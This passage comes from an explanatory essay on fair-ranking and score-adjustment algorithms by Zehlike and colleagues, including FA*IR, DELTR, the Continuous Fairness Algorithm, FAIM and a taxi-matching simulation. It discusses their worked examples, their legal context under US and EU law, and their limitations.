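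The distinction may not protect DELTR. In the FairSearch demonstration, each item has only two features, a score and its group, so a linear model can raise the protected group's ranking only by adding a bonus for membership or giving the score less weight. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) warn that US courts increasingly reject formal numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose, especially in university admissions cases. A trained bonus for Black applicants looks very much like such a weight. But in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Pauline Kim argues that Ho, Xiang and others wrongly assume that every use of race needs a special justification, and that current law permits some race-conscious efforts to reduce bias.

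### Sharing jobs among taxi drivers

In *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets* (2019), Sühr, Biega, Zehlike, Gummadi and Chakraborty asked whether a ride-hailing platform making thousands of assignments a day could spread income more evenly among drivers without making passengers wait much longer. They judged fairness over many assignments rather than for each one, since a driver who does badly on Monday can make up for it later in the month. By their preferred standard, a driver's income over time should be proportional to the hours they are active.

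Their data came from a taxi company in a large Asian city and covered 1,462 drivers and 231,268 rides over about a month in 2016. The company appeared to send the nearest free taxi every time. Drivers were busy only about a fifth of the time, so jobs were scarce. The less successful half of drivers earned 28 percent of all income, and the least successful tenth earned almost nothing.

The researchers replayed the month in rounds of 90 seconds under different rules. They calculated a driver's income in kilometers, as the length of the ride minus the distance to the pickup, and used pickup distance as a proxy for waiting time. They measured inequality with the generalized entropy index, which is 0 when everyone earns the same. For two drivers who earn 50 and 150, the index is 0.125, close to the 0.137 that the nearest-driver rule produced.

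Under the worst-off-driver rule, the free driver who has earned least so far picks the most profitable ride, as long as it brings a gain. The balanced method uses an optimization program to choose among all possible assignments in a round, with the goals of bringing every driver's earnings closer to those of the highest earner so far and keeping pickups short. A parameter sets the weight of each goal, and the balanced method weights them equally. The table shows changes compared with the nearest-driver rule.

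| Rule | Mean income | Inequality of total income | Inequality of hourly income | Total pickup distance | Median pickup distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off driver first | −41% | −99.6% | −21% | +190% | +285% |
| Same, by hourly income | −42% | −69% | −97% | +194% | +286% |
| Balanced | +1.0% | −2.5% | −4.7% | −4.3% | −2.7% |
| Balanced, by hourly income | +1.0% | −3.1% | −0.8% | −4.4% | −4.0% |
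| Driver equality only | +0.3% | −13% | −6.6% | −1.3% | +3.9% |
| Driver equality only, by hourly income | −2.7% | +135% | +444% | +13% | +30% |
| Passengers only | +1.0% | +1.6% | −1.2% | −4.6% | −4.1% |

The worst-off-driver rule made total incomes almost equal, but at a low level. The average pickup distance rose from about 1.6 to 4.6 kilometers. With an average ride of 8.9 kilometers, this cut a driver's gain per ride from 7.3 to 4.3. The rule also penalized long hours, because someone who worked twice as long earned about the same total. Applying it to hourly income fixed this problem but not the loss of income.

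Zehlike's slides give some of these results correctly and others incorrectly. They correctly show mean income falling by over 40 percent under the worst-off-driver rule. They also show waiting time rising by 400 percent, but in the paper total pickup distance rose by 190 percent and the median by 285 percent. The median rose to nearly 400 percent of its earlier value, which may have been mistaken for a rise of 400 percent. For the balanced method, the slides give a reduction in inequality of about 25 percent. The paper gives 2.5 to 3.1 percent, and 13 percent for the version that considers only driver equality. A misplaced decimal point could explain the difference. The slides correctly show that income rose slightly and waits fell slightly under the balanced method.

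The two gains are the same gain, so together they aren't strong evidence that fairness doesn't reduce efficiency. Since the total length of all rides is fixed, every kilometer saved on pickups adds a kilometer to driver income. In this model, therefore, raising average income can't conflict with reducing average waiting time.

The gain did not come from fairness, since the version that considered only passengers did slightly better than the balanced one on both income and pickup distance, though it made total incomes a little less equal. It probably beat the nearest-driver rule partly because the program assigns all passengers in a round together, while the rule takes them one at a time. Sühr and colleagues call the improvement for passengers an artifact of the data, in which drivers happened to end up closer to their next customers, and do not expect it in general.

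The balanced method shows that a platform can reduce inequality a little without a loss compared with the nearest-driver rule. But inequality in hourly income, the standard the researchers prefer, fell by less than 5 percent in both versions.

When the program aimed only to equalize hourly income, hourly inequality rose more than fivefold, and drivers with more than nine active days earned close to nothing per hour. The program compared everyone with the highest hourly income any driver had ever reached, even if that driver had since gone offline. It could close the gap fastest by giving jobs to newcomers, because a gain of 7 kilometers adds 0.07 kilometers per round to the average of a driver with 100 active rounds, but only 0.0007 to that of a driver with 10,000. The researchers suggest replacing this target with the highest hourly income among drivers who are currently free.

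These results come from a simulation. The researchers reconstructed the rides from incomplete taxi logs and assumed that driving speed was constant and nobody would refuse an assignment. The data did not identify passengers, so the researchers could not test whether waiting times even out over several trips. The optimization was also too slow for live use.

Xu and Xu (2024), in *Exploring the Tradeoff Between System Profit and Income Equality Among Ride-hailing Drivers*, treat the conflict between the platform's profit and equal incomes as a problem to manage. They develop algorithms that balance the two goals and analyze how far the algorithms can fall short because future requests are unknown.

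## Choosing among definitions of fairness

FA\*IR and DELTR each commit the user to one kind of group fairness. Zehlike has also worked on methods for users who want a compromise between competing definitions. The first, the Continuous Fairness Algorithm, blends group fairness with individual fairness. Zehlike, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the mathematician Emil Wiedemann presented it in *Matching Code and Law* (2017).

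### Two worldviews

The algorithm takes existing scores, such as credit scores, and adjusts them by group. The right size for the adjustment depends on why the groups score differently. Zehlike and her coauthors borrow two extreme answers from Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, who distinguish people's true qualities from the measured ones.

Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements are accurate, so a gap between groups is real. This view favors individual fairness, with the scores left unchanged. Under "we're all equal", the groups have the same distribution of true qualities, so any gap comes from bias or poor measurement. This view favors statistical parity. Nobody can tell from data alone which view is right, because the true qualities cannot be observed. The algorithm therefore has a parameter, θ (theta), which the user sets to 0 for the first view, 1 for the second, or any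 value in between.

### How θ moves the scores

At θ = 1, all groups must end up with the same distribution of scores. **Optimal transport** is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement, measured here by the squared distance that each score moves. If each person has a single score, the least movement keeps everyone in the same order within each group, so a woman who outscores 80 percent of women before the move still does so afterwards.

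The common target is the **barycenter**, a distribution in the middle of the groups. It is the one that all groups can reach at the lowest average cost, weighted by group size. θ determines how far each score travels toward it:

new score = (1 − θ) × raw score + θ × score at the barycenter

Suppose equal numbers of men and women take a test. Their scores are normally distributed with the same spread, but the men average 60 and the women 50. The barycenter of the two distributions has a mean of 55, so moving the scores all the way to it subtracts five points from every man's score and adds five to every woman's.

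| θ | Men's mean | Women's mean | Man who scored 55 | Woman who scored 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 57.5 |
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 50 | 60 |

At θ = 0.5, a woman ends up five points ahead of a man with the same raw score. If biased measurement accounts for half of the ten-point gap, she really was five points better. If the test was accurate, the two were equally good and the adjustment puts the man at a disadvantage.

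Zehlike and colleagues prove that, of all the methods that give the groups identical distributions, theirs with θ = 1 changes the scores least and best preserves the differences between members of the same group. In the example, the average squared change is 25. Giving every woman ten points and leaving the men's scores unchanged would also achieve parity, but the average squared change would be 50.

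The theorem matters less for rankings than for uses such as loan terms, where the score itself counts. Both solutions in the example put people in the same order. With a single score, any adjustment that gives every group the same distribution and keeps the order within each group ranks people by their standing in their own group. The theorem also treats closeness to the raw scores as usefulness to the decision maker, which is odd at θ = 1, where the usual reason for the adjustment is that those scores are biased.

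### The 80 percent rule

In US law, a selection procedure becomes suspect if members of a disadvantaged group have less than 80 percent of the favored group's chance of selection. For the EU, legal scholars put the threshold at 75 percent. An employer can raise θ until the procedure passes.

Suppose the scores in the example have a standard deviation of 10 and the employer accepts everyone above 55. On raw scores, the employer accepts 69 percent of men and 31 percent of women, so the ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's is 0.45. The ratio rises to 0.67 at θ = 0.5 and reaches 0.8 at about θ = 0.72. If the employer accepts only the top tenth of all applicants, θ has to be about 0.87 for the ratio to reach 0.8, so no single value below 1 guarantees that ratio for every selection.

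A procedure that falls short can still be legal if the employer justifies it as a proportionate means to a legitimate end, which is easier if the gap is small. But the law also limits corrections. The Court of Justice of the EU does not allow an automatic, unconditional preference for one group at the point of selection. Zehlike and her coauthors believe that their algorithm can comply as long as a human can overrule the result, because it sets no quota and builds on each candidate's score. That is open to doubt, because every woman in the example gains the same number of points for being a woman, which resembles the numerical weights that Ho and Xiang warn about.

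### Where the algorithm fails

The researchers tested the algorithm on 21,792 American law students, ranked by admission test score. On raw scores, Black students' share of the top 500 was less than a fifth of their share of all students. At θ = 1 the two shares were about equal in the top 500, and NDCG fell by at most 1.2 percent. At cutoffs between about 600 and 1,200, however, Black students' share of the list fell below 80 percent of their share of all students again, although in theory θ = 1 gives parity at every cutoff.

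In a simulation with 100,000 people in six groups, the most disadvantaged group did not reach the 80 percent mark until place 91,000, even at θ = 1. The mathematics assumes large groups and very finely graded scores, which the software can only approximate. At θ = 0 the method should change nothing, but the software replaced 28 percent of the top 600 law students. Zehlike and colleagues conclude that the method does not suit selections of only 10 to 100 people. That rules out a recruiter's first page of results, which is what she and her coauthors designed FA\*IR for.

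They also warn about a disadvantaged group that happens to score well. If the women had averaged 60 and the men 50, setting θ to 0.5 would take 2.5 points from every woman. FA\*IR would not penalize the women, because it sets only a minimum. The researchers advise users to look at the raw scores first and, if necessary, choose a separate θ for each group. A bank could also use a higher θ for Black men if its scores understate their creditworthiness most.

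### Three criteria that exclude one another

In *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues turn to definitions of fairness that compare scores with what later happened. Hacker and Wiedemann are again among the coauthors. Suppose a bank estimates each applicant's probability of repaying a loan. Three reasonable demands are:

- **Calibration within groups:** the average score in each group equals the share of the group that repays.
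- **Balance for the positive class:** people who repay have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who default have the same average score in both groups.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that a score can almost never meet all three. Suppose 60 of 100 men repay, but only 40 of 100 women. If y is the average score of those who repay and x that of those who default, balance requires both to be the same for men and women. Calibration then requires:

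60y + 40x = 60
40y + 60x = 40

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so the bank would have to predict every outcome perfectly. The conflict disappears only if it can do that or if both groups repay at the same rate.

The Fair Interpolation Method (FAIM) lets users compromise between three fairness criteria. It first calculates three new score distributions for each group, one per criterion. For calibration, it replaces a woman's score of 0.7, for example, with the share of women with that score who repaid in the past. For one kind of balance, it moves the scores of people who repaid in both groups to a common barycenter, and for the other it does the same for people who defaulted. The user then assigns three weights that add up to 1, and FAIM moves each group's scores to the weighted barycenter of its three distributions. Zehlike and colleagues cannot rule out that a mixture makes all three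 criteria worse, but they did not see this happen.

The researchers first simulated 100,000 loan applicants and a model that overrated one group and underrated the other. The model approved 87 percent of the uncreditworthy people in the favored group and rejected 99 percent of the creditworthy people in the other. With equal weights on the definitions of fairness, FAIM lowered these figures to 56 and 45 percent and raised accuracy from 85.2 to 88.3 percent.

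FAIM did not fully achieve even a single criterion, though. With all the weight on balance for the uncreditworthy, it should have approved them at equal rates in both groups, but it approved 39.2 percent in the favored group and 1.6 percent in the other. This is probably because future repayment is unknown, so the software has to treat everyone in a group with the same raw score alike.

FAIM changed almost nothing when applied to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, because it reclassified only people close to the line between low and high risk. Of those with a score of 5, which counts as high risk, 49.5 percent of the men and 38.7 percent of the women reoffended. Calibration moved the women to low risk but left the men at high risk. The researchers recommend abandoning the model because it amounts to random guessing, which they see no point in making fair.

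### Zalando's rankings and EU law

The third experiment is the clearest public link between Zehlike's research and Zalando's shop. On October 27, 2021, the team collected ranking scores for 81,048 items of women's clothing. The experiment compared two groups of brands, those whose items customers saw often and those whose items they saw rarely. An item counted as relevant if enough of the customers who saw it clicked on it. The table shows the share of relevant items that the scores wrongly marked as irrelevant.

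| Weighting | High-visibility brands | Low-visibility brands |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 76% | 99% |
| Calibration only | 40% | 81% |
| Balance for relevant articles only | 80% | 90% |
| Equal weights | 71% | 88% |

Calibration helped both little-known and high-visibility brands but widened the gap between them from 23 to 42 points. Balance for relevant articles narrowed the gap to 9 points, partly by missing more articles from high-visibility brands. The choice of weights therefore determines whether little-known brands gain in absolute terms or relative to high-visibility ones.

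The results come from a snapshot, and the researchers do not report that Zalando used FAIM in its shop. They note that rarely shown articles have fewer chances to be clicked, so the data used to define relevance already favor well-known brands.

The researchers argue that EU law demands several kinds of fairness at once without ranking them. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to limit discrimination and ensure sufficient accuracy, but gives no guidance on what to do when these aims conflict. For small loans, they suggest a weight of 0.5 for calibration, 0.35 for balance among people who would repay and 0.15 for balance among those who would default. For large loans, where a default does more damage, they would give balance among defaulters more weight than balance among repayers.

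The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to apply "fair and non-discriminatory" conditions to their rankings, and violations can bring fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The meaning of "fair and non-discriminatory" is still unsettled. The researchers speculate that courts might in future require equal error rates, which FAIM could then help implement.

FAIM also depends on reliable records of past outcomes. If those records are biased, or if a measure of quality does not mean the same thing for both groups, Zehlike and her coauthors recommend a method such as FA\*IR, which tests representation without using such records.

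### The values inside a method

Zehlike's survey with Ke Yang and Julia Stoyanovich, published in two parts in 2022, applies the same thinking to the whole field. The three researchers write that fairness is "never purely technical". They classify methods by the groups each method can handle, the type of bias it addresses, its moral goal and the stage at which it intervenes.

Bias can exist in society before anyone builds a ranking. It can also be technical, as when two equally good candidates cannot share first place, or emerge in use, as when searchers learn to trust whatever appears at the top. The survey identifies a method's moral goal by the worldview it assumes and the definition of equal opportunity it uses. Under formal equality of opportunity, the best-qualified candidate should win. A stricter version also requires that the test not favor the privileged, such as those who can afford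 SAT coaching. Substantive equality of opportunity, the aim of Zehlike's thesis, extends to people's chances over a lifetime.

Two measures of exposure by Singh and Joachims reflect different moral positions. One requires both groups to receive the same average exposure, which fits the view that "we're all equal". The other requires exposure in proportion to measured relevance, which takes the scores at face value. A developer who picks one because it is easier to program is still making a moral choice. The survey also finds a profound difference in values in how FA\*IR and DetGreedy choose between groups that are due the same place, although that conflict arises only with at least four groups.

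Assigning values to other people's methods also takes judgment. Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge that many papers do not state their assumptions and that many methods fit no single category. They ask researchers to state their values and explain why a dataset suits the task. By that standard, they criticize studies that use COMPAS to test methods for distributing opportunities, including FA\*IR. They also question Singh and Joachims's finding that their own method beats DELTR, because the two methods measure exposure differently and address different biases.

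### What a single ranking leaves out

A second critique comes from *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022), a review that Zehlike co-wrote. It argues that most of the field studies one ranking at a time and ignores the consequences. Much of this criticism applies to her own methods.

A high position does not guarantee a benefit. If employers discriminate against the women they see, neither FA\*IR's minimums nor DELTR's equal exposure will get those women hired. Effects also build up over time, because early clicks raise an item's later rankings. FA\*IR, DELTR and both interpolation methods adjust scores or rankings without modeling this feedback. The taxi study is an exception, as Patro and colleagues note. Its attempt to equalize hourly pay backfired in a way that a single round would not have revealed.

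People and companies also respond to the rules. For example, sellers may list near-copies of a product to collect more of the exposure that a fair ranking guarantees. With FA\*IR, one protected seller's copies could fill several places meant for different sellers.

The data may also be uncertain. All four methods need each person's group membership, but platforms often lack this information or have to guess it. In the XING data for FA\*IR, Zehlike and her coauthors inferred gender from first names and profile pictures. DELTR and other exposure methods also need estimates of how much attention each position attracts, which depends on the page layout. FAIM is the most demanding because it also needs true outcomes. Errors in the scores don't affect whether a list passes FA\*IR's test, but they do affect which candidates are on the list.

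Patro and colleagues recommend simulating long-term effects in specific settings and collecting better data. They concede that simulations also rest on assumptions, including moral ones.

### Who sets θ

In *Beyond Incompatibility*, Zehlike and her coauthors write that FAIM is "not a means of ethical reasoning" and leave the choice of weights to the decision maker, within the law. The 2017 paper calls for a broad democratic debate about θ, ideally followed by guidance from legislators. An auditing firm or a public agency could then convert the scores, though the paper acknowledges that either might have conflicts of interest.

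They advise setting θ higher the more biased the scores probably are, which is a factual question. On moral grounds, they also advise a higher θ for decisions that shape people's futures, such as university admissions and large loans, and a lower θ for those that mainly reward past performance. They tentatively put job applications in the second category, which is debatable, since a job can shape someone's income for decades.

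The value of θ alone does not show which consideration led someone to choose it. If an employer wants θ = 0.3 and a works council wants 0.7, they may disagree about how biased the test is, and further research could narrow that disagreement. Or they may disagree about what the employer owes disadvantaged applicants, which research cannot settle.

The parameter makes the decision easier to examine, because an employer can publish a number and others can challenge it. But the employer can also use the algorithm without publishing the number. A company that sets θ itself has a reason to choose the lowest value that keeps it out of court. Zehlike and colleagues even present it as an advantage that organizations can weigh how much they want to correct a result against the risk of liability. In the example with the cutoff of 55, such a company would stop at 0.72, even if the whole gap between men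 and women came from a biased test.
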